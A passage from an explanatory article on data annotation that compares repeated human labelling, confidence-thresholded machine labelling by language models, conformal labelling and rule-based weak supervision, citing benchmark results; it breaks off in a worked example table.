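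The number of labels worth buying also depends on the price of the item. If obtaining an item costs three times as much as labelling it once, an item with five labels costs twice as much as an item with one. When labels were 60% accurate, buying half as many items and labelling each five times did at least as well on all 12 datasets as labelling every item once.

Sheng and colleagues gave each item three labels, then bought more labels for items where both the votes and a trained model's predictions were uncertain. Average accuracy was 79.5%, against 73.7% for relabelling every item equally. Choosing items only by how evenly their votes were split worked badly in the long run, because the same few items kept getting more labels, while items that the first three people had all labelled wrongly never got any more.

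In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) assume that unlabelled items are free, and they grade labellers without having any item labelled twice. They train a model on the raw labels, treat its predictions as provisionally correct, and score each labeller against them. Then they retrain the model, giving more weight to labels from people who scored well. For this to work, each labeller has to label many items, and the model has to learn the real pattern rather than the mistakes. If labellers share a mistake, the model may learn it, and labellers who avoid the mistake may then score lower.

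For yes/no items and equally good labellers, their upper limit on the model's excess error is proportional to

√r / ((1 − 2β) × √N)

N is the total number of labels, r is the number per item, and β is the average weight that those r labels leave on the wrong answer. More labels per item shrink β but raise √r. When labellers are 90% accurate, the part that depends on r is about 1.6 with one label and 1.9 with three, so one label per item is better. At 75% accuracy it is 4.0 with one label and 3.3 with three or five, so repeated labels are better. Khetan and colleagues put the crossover at 82.5% accuracy.

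The formula only sets a limit on the error, and single labels did better in practice than it suggests. In one simulation, a fifth of the labellers were always right and the others guessed among ten kinds of image, so only about 28% of labels were correct. One label per image gave the best model, although the standard way of grading labellers did better with five than with one because it needs several people to label the same image. Single labels also did best with real crowd labels from MS-COCO, an image dataset.

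In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compare training on every label with training on the majority vote, for a model that separates two classes with a straight boundary. With m labels per item, if the model correctly describes how labellers err, the variance of the learned boundary shrinks roughly as 1/m when training on every label, but only as 1/√m when training on majority votes. If the model describes labeller errors incorrectly, extra labels stop helping when training on all of them, but the variance under majority voting still shrinks as 1/√m.

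A budget of B labels covers B/m items with m labels each. Ignoring constant factors, these rates give a variance proportional to 1/B if the model is right and trains on every label, so the choice of m makes no difference. If it trains on majority votes, the variance is proportional to √m/B, so nine labels per item would take about three times the budget to match single labels. These figures leave out the cost of obtaining items, which favours repeated labels.

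Training on majority votes also makes a model overconfident. If 75% of labellers would call a text unsafe, a majority of five will call it unsafe 89.6% of the time, and a model trained on those majorities learns the higher figure. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models trained on majority votes had worse calibration and more errors.

Test sets differ from training sets because no training step averages out the labelling mistakes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) puts the best number of raters per item at 40 for comparing systems on DICES, a safety dataset, or at 100 when the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items.

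### Preference comparisons

Most of this theory concerns items with a fixed set of classes. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, extend the idea behind Dawid and Skene's method to preference labels by adding a reliability β for each labeller to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

When answer A leads by two points, a labeller with β = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks at random. A negative β means the labeller tends to choose the worse answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers' scores and each labeller's β, without using gold labels. It still worked in tests with many random and hostile labellers.

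No pair needs to be judged twice, but the pairs have to share answers. If each answer appears in only one comparison, one labeller's choices can't be linked to another's. The mirror-image problem also returns, because reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Shejole and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

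Hard items in preference data are mostly pairs of nearly equal answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that label accuracy depends on both the labeller's ability and the gap in quality between the answers. With a gap of 0.2 points, one good labeller picks the better answer 55% of the time and a majority vote of three does so 57% of the time, so repeat labels barely improve accuracy. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reward models got worse as the share of nearly equal pairs rose from 10% to 80%.

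A developer can instead make each comparison more informative. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends that labellers choose the best answer from a larger set when human labels are scarce. It recommends smaller sets and more comparisons when labels are cheap, for example because a model supplies them.

### One right answer per item

Voting, Dawid and Skene's method and the reliability scores all assume that each item has one right answer, or that each pair of answers has one true gap between them, and that disagreement is error. *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of a right answer that doesn't depend on who votes the central philosophical commitment of such results. A badly posed question, such as "Is this joke harmful?" without specifying to whom, may have no such answer.

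If 60% of people find the joke harmful, a random panel of 101 will label it "harmful" by majority vote about 98% of the time. The larger panel identifies the majority opinion reliably, but the resulting label doesn't record that the other 40% disagree.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two versions of DICES, in which more than 50 people rated each conversation. The method gave a single label more than 99% probability on 92% of the items in one version and 98% in the other. It accounted for the many "unsafe" votes on conversations it classed as safe by estimating that raters recognised safe conversations only 50–61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli's interpretation is that the method wrongly treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but he notes that someone who believes each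 item has one true label could say the method worked correctly.

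## Benchmark tests of how error grows as a model labels more

Researchers test these methods on benchmarks, which are datasets that already have gold labels. They let a model label part of the data and compare its labels with the gold ones. In the results below, "error" means how often the two differ.

### Validation labels and safety margins

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested labelling in rounds on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. They allowed at most 10% of the machine labels to be wrong and gave the model up to 10,000 human labels to train on. They varied the number of validation labels and ran each test with and without a safety margin of a quarter of a standard deviation.

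| Validation labels | Coverage, no margin | Error, no margin | Coverage, with margin | Error, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 4,000 | 0.7% | 13.9% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 6,000 | 17.3% | 14.2% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| 8,000 | 36.4% | 14.0% | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 43.8% | 13.4% | 32.2% | 9.0% |

Coverage was almost zero with 4,000 validation labels, probably because the researchers set a separate threshold for each class, which left about 20 validation labels per class. More validation labels raised coverage steeply, but without the margin they hardly reduced the error, which stayed near 14% because some thresholds met the error limit only by chance. With 10,000 validation labels, the margin brought the error under the limit and lowered coverage by about 12 points. Even then, 20,000 human labels yielded machine labels for only a third of the images.

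The number of training labels affected coverage much more than error. With 10,000 validation labels and the margin, raising it from 2,000 to 10,000 increased coverage from 17.5% to 32.3%, while the error stayed near 9%. A single pass over the data, with the same labels and limit, covered only 22%.

A task with two classes needs far fewer validation labels. When the model sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, 200 validation labels were enough to cover 83% of the reviews with 4.8% error, just inside a 5% limit. With 1,000 validation labels, the error was 4.7% without the margin. Adding the margin cut the error to 1.6% but also cut coverage from 93% to 70%, so it was more cautious than this task required.

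### Learning better confidence scores

In these tests the confidence score was the probability the classifier assigned to its own answer. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, replaced it with a score from a second, smaller network. This network takes the classifier's last two layers as input and is trained on some of the validation labels to score right answers above wrong ones. They used the remaining validation labels to set the thresholds.

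The first test compared the usual scores with the learned ones in a single round on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using a classifier that was right only 55% of the time and a 5% error limit. With the usual scores, the classifier labelled 2.9% of the images and got 10% of those wrong. With the learned scores, it labelled 50% and got 3.4% wrong. A perfect ranking would have allowed about 58% coverage at 5% error, so the learned scores identified nearly all the images that the classifier got right.

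The advantage held when they ran the full procedure in rounds, again with a 5% limit:

| Dataset | Usual scores | Rescaled scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14% covered, 4.8% wrong | 23% covered, 7.3% wrong | 79% covered, 3.0% wrong |
| 20 Newsgroups (news posts) | 48% covered, 6.0% wrong | 61% covered, 9.7% wrong | 81% covered, 2.5% wrong |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33% covered, 11.1% wrong | 37% covered, 16.3% wrong | 59% covered, 1.4% wrong |

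Rescaling, the common fix for poor calibration, raised both coverage and error on all three datasets, and the error ended above the limit each time. The learned scores did well on both coverage and error but needed many human labels. For CIFAR-10, the researchers allowed 10,000 labels for training, 8,000 for validation and 2,000 for tuning, against a pool of 40,000 images.

### Language models and a 5% limit on the whole dataset

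Candès and colleagues tested their sampling method on labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that they asked to state its confidence in each answer. The model labelled whether news articles leaned left, centre or right, whether headlines treated global warming as a serious concern, and whether texts contained misinformation. For comparison, they tested ResNet-152, an older image classifier, on ImageNet. They set the error limit for the finished dataset at 5%.

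The last two columns of the table show the results of accepting every label with a confidence above 90%. The final column gives the errors that Candès and colleagues report, divided by the share of labels accepted.

| Task and model | Error if the model labels everything | Machine-labelled under the 5% limit | Share with confidence above 90% | Error within that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media bias, GPT-4o | 37.7% | 14% | 18% | 17% |
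| Climate stance, GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28% | 63% | 16% |
| Misinformation, GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18% | 50% | 14% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 60% | 60% | 5% |

ResNet-152 made more mistakes on ImageNet than GPT-4o made on misinformation, yet it could label more than three times as much of the data. If each model's confidence had ranked all its right answers above its wrong ones, GPT-4o could have labelled 86% of the misinformation items within the 5% error limit, and ResNet-152 could have labelled 83% of ImageNet. The difference came largely from how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Dataset size may explain some of it, since checking a sample costs relatively less in a large dataset. But the final column, which involves no checking sample, also shows a gap. When confidence was above 90%, GPT-4o was wrong about one time in seven on misinformation, and ResNet-152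 was wrong about one time in twenty on ImageNet.

A fixed confidence threshold gave unpredictable results. Accepting labels above 90% confidence led to error rates of 3.0% in the finished media-bias dataset, 7.1% in the misinformation dataset and 10.1% in the climate dataset, so only the media-bias dataset met the limit. Raising the threshold to 95% brought all three within the limit, but GPT-4o then labelled only 2.7% of the misinformation items. On media bias, the 90% threshold kept more machine labels than the sampling method did because it used no labels for checking. However, a developer would need the gold labels to know that this threshold was safe.

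Better confidence scores helped here too. When Candès and colleagues grouped the articles by the political leaning of their source and corrected GPT-4o's confidence separately in each group, the share labelled by machine rose from 14% to 17%. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) reused the same GPT-4o labels and found that its simpler threshold method saved more human checking after a similar correction. A method designed to be as efficient as possible saved even more, often close to the maximum possible.

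The largest gain came from using two models. On media bias, GPT-4o alone could label 14% of the articles and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8%. A router that chose between them for each article raised this to 42% with the same 5% limit. Candès and colleagues report this result for one task only. They trained the router and new confidence scores together on a small expert-labelled set, so some of the gain may come from the scores.

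### Limiting errors among the accepted labels

Huang and colleagues used CLIP, an image model, to label images from ImageNet, and measured how many of the machine labels were wrong when the error limit applied to the whole dataset. Under a 5% limit, 12.9% of the machine labels were wrong, and under a 10% limit, 18.5% were.

Their own method, conformal labelling, limits the share of errors among the labels it accepts. With a 10% limit and usually 1,000 human-labelled calibration items, the average error among accepted labels was between 9.8% and 10.0% on every image and exam-question benchmark they tried. The share of labels accepted varied by model. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was wrong on 40% of all questions, and the method accepted 21% of its answers. The 70-billion version was wrong on 29%, and the method accepted 55%.

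Two models with similar accuracy had very different coverage on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was wrong on 6.6% of the problems and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 6.2%. With a 5% limit, the method accepted 93% of Qwen's answers but 48% of DeepSeek's.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of model. Huang and colleagues gave the same Qwen model harder problems and a 2.5% limit. The method accepted 27% of the correct answers when they scored each answer by the probabilities of its words, and 95% when they asked the model several times and scored each answer by how often it recurred. Part of this gain came from higher accuracy, because the most common answer was wrong on 6.2% of the problems, compared with 8.9% for a single attempt.

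A single run can exceed the error limit even when the average across runs meets it. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a larger Qwen model exceeded the 10% limit in 48% of runs with 1,000 calibration labels, though nine runs in ten stayed below 11.5%. With only ten calibration labels, one run in ten had an error rate above 21%.

Error can stay within the limit overall but exceed it in parts of the data. In the same test, the error rate among accepted answers to machine-learning questions exceeded the 10% limit. Running the method separately for each subject fixed this, but each subject then needs its own calibration labels. Huang and colleagues also calibrated an image classifier on ordinary photographs and let it label artificially brightened ones. Its accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53%, while the error rate among accepted labels rose only from 10% to about 12%. Other kinds of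 change in the data might raise that error rate more.

### Stated confidence in 2026 models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now far behind the leading models. Tests show that some newer models' confidence has become a good guide to whether their labels are correct, while for others it is useless or misleading.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) measured models' accuracy on the items they were most confident about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all items and 98.7% of its most confident 30%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92.4% and 96.8%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally accurate at every confidence threshold, so raising the threshold would have discarded labels without improving the rest. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate when it was more confident, getting 85.3% of all items right but only 11.3% of its most confident 10%.

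Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model in another test, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), so a highly accurate model can still give little help in choosing which labels to trust. In the same test, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell quickly within one model family, from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. A single human tester had a gap of 0.053 and answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 76.0% for Opus 4.6.

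The same confidence threshold can have different effects for different models. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three models labelled text for the teaching methods it described. Claude Opus's agreement with the human labels was 54 percentage points higher on its most confident labels than on its least confident ones. GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent everything to people. Gemini Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.7 on more than 91% of its labels, and below 0.9 its confidence was almost unrelated to quality.

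In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial "decision model", which chooses from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* found that Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 38% of the items in a typical task, and that 81.5% of those labels were right. The researchers had predicted at least 85% beforehand. Jev's probabilities were closer to its actual accuracy than the probabilities of 16 of the 19 language models in the comparison were to theirs, but three Claude models did better.

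The same test helps explain why sorting by confidence failed so badly on the empathy task. None of the 22 models scored above random guessing, though a smaller model trained on human labels for that task had scored more than twice as high in 2023. Sorting by confidence cannot find many good labels if the models cannot tell the categories apart. Models can still report high confidence in wrong labels, so a developer has to check each new labelling task against some human labels.

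Error also varies by language. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna on user requests in many languages. Even with a separate confidence threshold for each language, chosen to hold the error at 5%, the model could label 80% of the English requests, 14 points more than in the average language. When it labelled half of the requests in each language, its error was 0% in English and up to 9% in others. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, no threshold brought its error down to 5% in any of 15 languages. The thresholds were chosen on the same data used to measure the results, so a developer who fixed them in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

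### Preference labels and ratings

Confidence helps less on questions of preference than on questions of fact. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) raised Jev's confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 on three kinds of judgement:

| Task | Accuracy at 0.7 | Accuracy at 0.95 | Share kept at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an answer is correct | 94.9% | 99.2% | 28.0% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 78.7% | 86.7% | 38.2% |
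| Rating an answer on a scale | 46.9% | 69.3% | 1.7% |

On preferences, Jev still disagreed with the human choice on about one pair in eight after leaving more than 60% of the data unlabelled. Some of these disagreements probably reflect differences between the human labellers, which no threshold can remove.

A model that compares answers may also favour whichever comes first, and can do so with high confidence. *SCOPE* (2026) asks the model about each pair in both orders and combines the two results into one uncertainty score, so a preference that flips with the order counts as uncertain. It then sets a threshold that limits errors among the accepted preferences, much as conformal labelling does.

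Results can look better than they are when human labels are used wherever the models' labels are not accepted. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had four models, including GPT-4o, rate the follow-up questions that a search engine offers when a query is ambiguous. On the preference task, they accepted the models' majority rating when the average stated confidence was at least 90% and the four models' confidence levels were similar. The models supplied 45% of the ratings under this rule. Agreement with the crowd workers' ratings, measured by a form of kappa that penalises larger misses more, was 0.76 for the combined human and model ratings and at most 0.33 for any single model.

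However, the ratings that the models did not supply were the crowd workers' own, which can't be wrong by this measure. The combined ratings differed from the crowd workers' on 239 of 1,034 items, so all 239 errors must be among the roughly 465 ratings that the models supplied. About half of the models' confident ratings were therefore wrong, mostly by one point on the five-point scale.

### Safety labels

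Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models on 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. About half the items were harmful, and each model had to decide whether to flag each one. Most of the models were small, open ones released in 2024, so the results are better evidence of how confidence works on safety questions than of the best performance available now.

The last column of the table gives the error averaged over every level of coverage, from only the most confident items to all of them. If a model's confidence were unrelated to whether its labels were correct, this average would equal its error on all items.

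| Model | Error on all items | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Average error over all levels of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 0.126 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.3% | 0.146 | 9.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 0.168 | 8.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 0.127 | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 0.368 | 30.0% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B were equally well calibrated, but Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes much better than OLMo's did. Gemma-2-9B made more mistakes than GPT-4.1 mini on the full set, but slightly fewer on average when only the labels each model was most confident about were kept. With about 1,400 items, that small difference may be due to chance.

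A single error rate also combines two kinds of mistake, missing harmful items and flagging harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Llama's confidence was accurate on harmful items but far too high on the harmless items it flagged. Real moderation data usually contains a much smaller share of harmful material than these balanced sets. If 5% of items were harmful and Llama made the same kinds of mistakes, about 95% of the items it flagged would be harmless. A threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on a balanced benchmark could therefore put many harmless items in the "unsafe" class when used on real data.

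*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a labelling system in use on a video platform. The system accepts a machine label only when the model's score for a violation is above a very high threshold or below a very low one, and sends the rest to people. Reviewers check a sample of the accepted labels at the same rate as they check human ones, which can catch confident mistakes that pass the thresholds. The platform uses the machine labels to train its moderation models and to estimate how common violations are. A separate system, with its own review and appeals, decides whether to remove a video.

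## Benchmark tests of spreading labels from rules, concepts and similar examples

In the tests described so far, a model judged each item separately, and a threshold determined which judgements to keep. A developer can also use one human decision to label many items at once. A person might decide that comments containing "check out" are spam, or that a set of similar pictures all show cows, and a program then gives that label to every comment or picture that fits.

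"Concept propagation" is a plain description of this, not an established term. Researchers call it label propagation when labels pass between similar items. Labelling functions are rules, written by people or programs, that assign labels. Weak supervision is the general name for training models on labels made in such cheap, imperfect ways.

### Labelling a whole group at once

The simplest method shows a person a group of similar items and asks for one label. In 2015 Wigness, Draper and Beveridge, in *Efficient Label Collection for Unlabeled Image Datasets*, presented a system that does this for images:

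1. The program describes each image by a list of numbers, merges the most similar images into small groups, and merges those into larger groups until it has a tree.
2. It looks for places in the tree where the content seems to change. For each group, it finds the direction in which the images vary most and compares it with the same direction in the larger group above. It selects groups where this change is greater than in the groups directly above and below.
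3. A person looks at the selected groups, starting with the largest change. If more than half of a group's images show one class, the group gets that class's label. If no class has a majority, the person skips the group.
4. Every subgroup inherits the label, so the person never has to look at it.

The majority rule gives every item in a group the group's most common label, which is faster than labelling each item but less accurate. In a group of 60 cows and 40 sheep, one decision produces 100 labels, 40 of them wrong.

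Wigness and colleagues measured effort as the number of decisions divided by the number of images. On photographs of 13 kinds of scene, their method needed about a tenth of the effort of labelling every image to train a classifier nearly as good as one trained on full hand labels. A stricter method, which labelled only groups containing a single class, eventually did slightly better but took about three times as many decisions. These comparisons used the gold labels to simulate a person's decisions and counted every decision equally, although judging a group probably takes longer than judging one picture.

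The order in which people see the groups also affects accuracy and coverage. Showing the largest groups first was the fastest way to label images, after a slow start in which many groups were too mixed to label, but it gave the least accurate labels. The mistakes were systematic, because images of different classes end up in one group when they look alike. Coasts and highways, for example, both have a visible horizon.

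In a field trial, the program cut images from a military robot into 5,951 pieces, and one person labelled them in less than 45 minutes, or under half a second per piece. The accuracy is unknown because the images had no gold labels.

### Passing labels along a similarity graph

Label propagation, which dates from 2002, starts from labels on single items. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, tested it on tasks such as finding spam among text messages:

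1. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. The program connects every pair of texts whose lists are close enough.
3. It gives the human-labelled texts a fixed score of 1 for spam or 0 for not spam.
4. It replaces the score of every other text with the average score of its neighbours, and repeats this until the scores settle.
5. Texts that end above 0.5 get the label "spam" and texts below 0.5 "not spam". Texts that stay at 0.5 get no label.

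Suppose four texts form a chain, with a known spam message at one end and a known harmless one at the other. The two texts between them settle at 2/3 and 1/3, so each takes the label of the nearer end. The scores f that result from this averaging are the ones that minimise

Σ w(i, j) × (f(i) − f(j))²

where w(i, j) is 1 if texts i and j are connected and 0 if they are not. Connected texts with different scores add to the total, so the method assumes that neighbours usually share a label.

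A text can't get a label unless a path of connections links it to a labelled text. Allowing connections between more distant texts lets labels reach more of them but also links texts of different classes. The classifier that Pukdee and colleagues trained on the resulting labels was 95.2% accurate with an average of five connections per text message and 80.8% accurate with an average of 100.

They also prove an upper limit on the error, which adds a term for each step between a text and the nearest labelled one. The limit is lower when neighbours share labels and when more connections lead towards the labelled texts than away from them. It therefore matters which texts people label, as well as how many.

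### Combining rules that vote or abstain

A rule can reach texts that are not similar overall. One rule in the spam benchmarks labels a comment "spam" if it contains "check out" and otherwise abstains. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, describe the usual procedure, often called data programming:

1. Experts write rules, each of which votes for a label or abstains.
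2. A program applies every rule to every item and records the votes and abstentions in a table.
3. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is and combines the votes into a probability for each label. It can do this from the rules' agreements, much as Dawid and Skene's method does with human labellers.
4. The developer trains a final classifier on these probabilities. The classifier can then label items that no rule covered.

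Letting a rule abstain improves labelling because the rule does not have to guess where it has no evidence. Lam and colleagues compared rules that could abstain with rules that always had to vote, using a score from 0 to 1 that multiplies coverage by F1. Coverage was complete in both cases, and allowing abstention raised the score from 0.803 to 0.848 on YouTube comments, from 0.817 to 0.855 on news articles and from 0.599 to 0.623 on financial comments.

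Pukdee and colleagues joined rules to label propagation. In the basic version, each unlabelled text's score becomes

(sum of neighbours' scores + μ × rules' vote) / (number of neighbours + μ)

The number μ sets how much the rules' vote counts. When μ is 1, a text with a rules' vote of 0.2 and three neighbours that each score 0.9 gets a score of (2.7 + 0.2) / 4, or about 0.73. Other versions weight each rule by its estimated reliability, so a text on which three rules agree moves further towards their vote than a text to which only one rule applies.

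The table shows results from 100 human labels per task. YouTube and SMS are spam tasks, and CDR is a biomedical one. Snorkel is a standard program for combining rules, and Liger is a rival method that extends each rule to similar texts. Accuracy is calculated only on the texts each method labelled.

| Method | YouTube | SMS | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation alone | 12% covered, 100% right | 9% covered, 100% right | 2% covered, 100% right |
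| Rules alone (Snorkel) | 90% covered, 79% right | 48% covered, 92% right | 92% covered, 72% right |
| Liger | 100% covered, 81% right | 96% covered, 80% right | 82% covered, 51% right |
| Rules and graph combined | 90% covered, 94% right | 49% covered, 93% right | 92% covered, 74% right |

Label propagation alone had perfect accuracy, but this is less impressive because the figures include the 100 texts that already had human labels. A basketball video task is a better test because labels spread further there. Propagation covered 26% of the items and labelled 97% of those correctly.

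On YouTube, adding the graph to the rules raised accuracy from 79% to 94% without changing coverage. On SMS, Liger covered nearly twice as many messages as the combined method but was much less accurate. If both methods did equally well on the messages they both labelled, Liger was right on only about two thirds of the extra ones. Random guessing between two equally common classes would be right half the time.

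Pukdee and colleagues also report scores for the whole dataset, counting unlabelled texts as 50% right, as if someone had guessed. By this measure, Liger scores 78.6% on SMS and the combined method scores 71.0%. If people labelled the remaining messages with 75% accuracy, the combined method would score about 84% and Liger about 80%. But people would have to label half of the messages with the combined method, compared with 4% with Liger.

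### Rules against single examples

*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) compares writing or checking rules with labelling items one at a time, given a fixed amount of an expert's time. The paper's system, INTERVAL, starts with 20 labelled texts per class. It picks a text that is hard for the current model to classify and asks the expert for a label. It then proposes a rule that gives the same label to that text and at least 99 others, and the expert accepts or rejects the rule.

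Some rules label a text by the words it contains. Others use a language model to fill in a blank, such as the last word of "Overall, the experience is …" after a restaurant review. If the model fills in "terrible", the rule labels the review negative, so reviews that share no words can get the same label. For a news article about the Indian prime minister, the system proposed rules that would label any article containing "prime minister" or "international" as "World". The expert accepted the rule for "prime minister" but rejected the one for "international", which also appears in business news.

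The table shows the final classifier's F1 score, as a percentage averaged over six text-labelling tasks. A query is one expert decision about a text or a rule.

| Expert queries | Texts only | Texts and rules (INTERVAL) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| 100 | 76.1 | 82.8 |
| 250 | 79.9 | 86.2 |

Ten queries with INTERVAL did as well as 100 queries that asked only about texts. A classifier trained on gold labels for all the data scored 88.0. Queries about rules and queries about texts both helped, since INTERVAL scored only 78.2 when the expert judged rules but no new texts.

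Judging a rule may take longer than judging a text. Karamanolakis and colleagues calculated that judging a rule could take up to 5.2 times as long, on average, before it was better to label only texts. This limit ranged from twice as long for sorting questions by type to nine times as long for Yelp reviews.

A program, rather than real experts, decided which rules to accept. It accepted a rule if its accuracy on the texts it covered, calculated from the gold labels, was above a set level. A person would have to estimate that accuracy from the wording of the rule and perhaps a few examples, and would sometimes get it wrong. The comparison therefore probably overstates how well rules work.

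Karamanolakis and colleagues also tested whether precision (the share of labels that are right) or coverage matters more in a set of rules. They trained more than 1,000 combinations of rules and classifiers on each task and found the weights on precision and coverage that best predicted the final classifier's score. Precision got more weight than coverage on every task, between 0.54 and 1.00 out of a total of 1. A narrow but reliable set of rules can be enough, because the final classifier can learn from the items the rules cover and apply the pattern to the rest.

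### Rules that a program writes

Lam and colleagues' system, EXPONA, needs only a small set of labelled examples, about 1.5% of the data, and no expert to write or check rules. It uses three kinds of rule: word and phrase searches written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, small classifiers trained on word counts, and small classifiers trained on a language model's representation of the text. A classifier votes only when its confidence is above a threshold. The system then discards any rule whose accuracy on the labelled examples is less than 90% of the accuracy of the best rule of its kind.

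Across eleven datasets, EXPONA covered 98.9% of the items on average. Three earlier rule-writing systems covered 79% to 95%, and their labels were less accurate than EXPONA's on every dataset. One of these systems, for example, wrote rules that looked for phrases such as "terrible" and "rude staff". The rules missed a Yelp review whose author complained that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still showed opening hours.

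The benefit looks smaller compared with the simpler method of training a classifier directly on the same labelled examples. The table gives the final classifier's F1 score on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Trained on those examples only | Label propagation | EXPONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 18 | 0.713 | 0.695 | 0.870 |
| SMS spam | 77 | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.976 |
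| Financial comments | 87 | 0.504 | 0.583 | 0.617 |
| ChemProt | 241 | 0.355 | 0.282 | 0.365 |
| IMDB film reviews | 375 | 0.724 | 0.559 | 0.738 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 750 | 0.806 | 0.717 | 0.806 |

EXPONA helped a lot on YouTube comments and financial comments, where few labelled examples were available and the simple classifier did poorly, but it added little elsewhere. Label propagation did worse than the simple classifier on every dataset here except the financial one.

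All the systems did poorly on ChemProt, where statements about chemicals and proteins are sorted into ten kinds of relation, some very rare. The 241 labelled examples would include only two or three from a class that makes up 1% of the data, too few to find a reliable rule or to check one. One of the earlier systems scored zero on three rare classes. EXPONA labelled some items in the rare classes, but its labels there were poor, which Lam and colleagues blame on the shortage of examples.

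The overall score hides such failures because it weights each class by its size. Total failure on a class with 1% of the items lowers the score by at most 0.01. A rare category of harm in a safety dataset could be mislabelled in the same way with little effect on the reported result.

### Concepts that a language model names

A language model can also propose the concepts and mark where each one occurs. This approach comes from concept bottleneck models, which first identify the human-readable concepts in an item and then predict its label from those concepts alone. Originally, experts had to mark every concept on every training item. In semi-supervised versions, people mark only a small share and the rest is filled in automatically. In label-free versions, models do all the marking.

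Researchers at Apple and Harvard used a label-free version on safety data. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, built their concepts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the texts and listed every word or phrase relevant to safety.
2. A Google model turned each phrase into a list of numbers, and the program removed near-duplicates.
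3. The program grouped the remaining phrases, and GPT-4o named each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, became "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts.
4. The Google model did the same for each text. The program compared the text with all 483 concepts and marked the closest ones as present, about ten per text on average.

Marking 483 concepts on 30,000 texts by hand would take about 14.5 million yes/no decisions.

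The concept marks record what a text mentions, but not whether it is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues separated these two judgements so that they could compare how different labellers weigh the same content. For each labeller, they trained a simple model to predict the safe/unsafe labels from the concept marks alone.

The evidence that the marks are accurate is indirect, because the tests measure how well the concepts predict safety labels, and a model can predict well even if some of the marks are wrong. The simple models matched each dataset's own labels 90–91% of the time on the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, and 76–77% of the time on WildGuardMix with the same 483 concepts. Oesterling and colleagues say their results depend heavily on how the concepts are made and marked, and leave a rigorous comparison of the options to future work.

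The marking step has two weaknesses. It marks at least one concept on every text, so even a soup recipe gets a safety concept. It also relies on similarity, which measures how close a text is to a topic but not who said what. For a dataset of conversations, the researchers needed concepts that identify the speaker, such as "model: changing the subject", so they had a small language model read each conversation and mark the concepts. This was practical because there were only 350 conversations.

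### The 1,000 items again

In the worked example, people labelled the 200 hardest items with 75% accuracy, and 91% of labels in the whole dataset were correct. Suppose a rule covers 160 of those items and people label the other 40.

| Who labels the last 200 items | Human labels | Right among the 200 | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label all of them | 200 | 150 | 91.0% |
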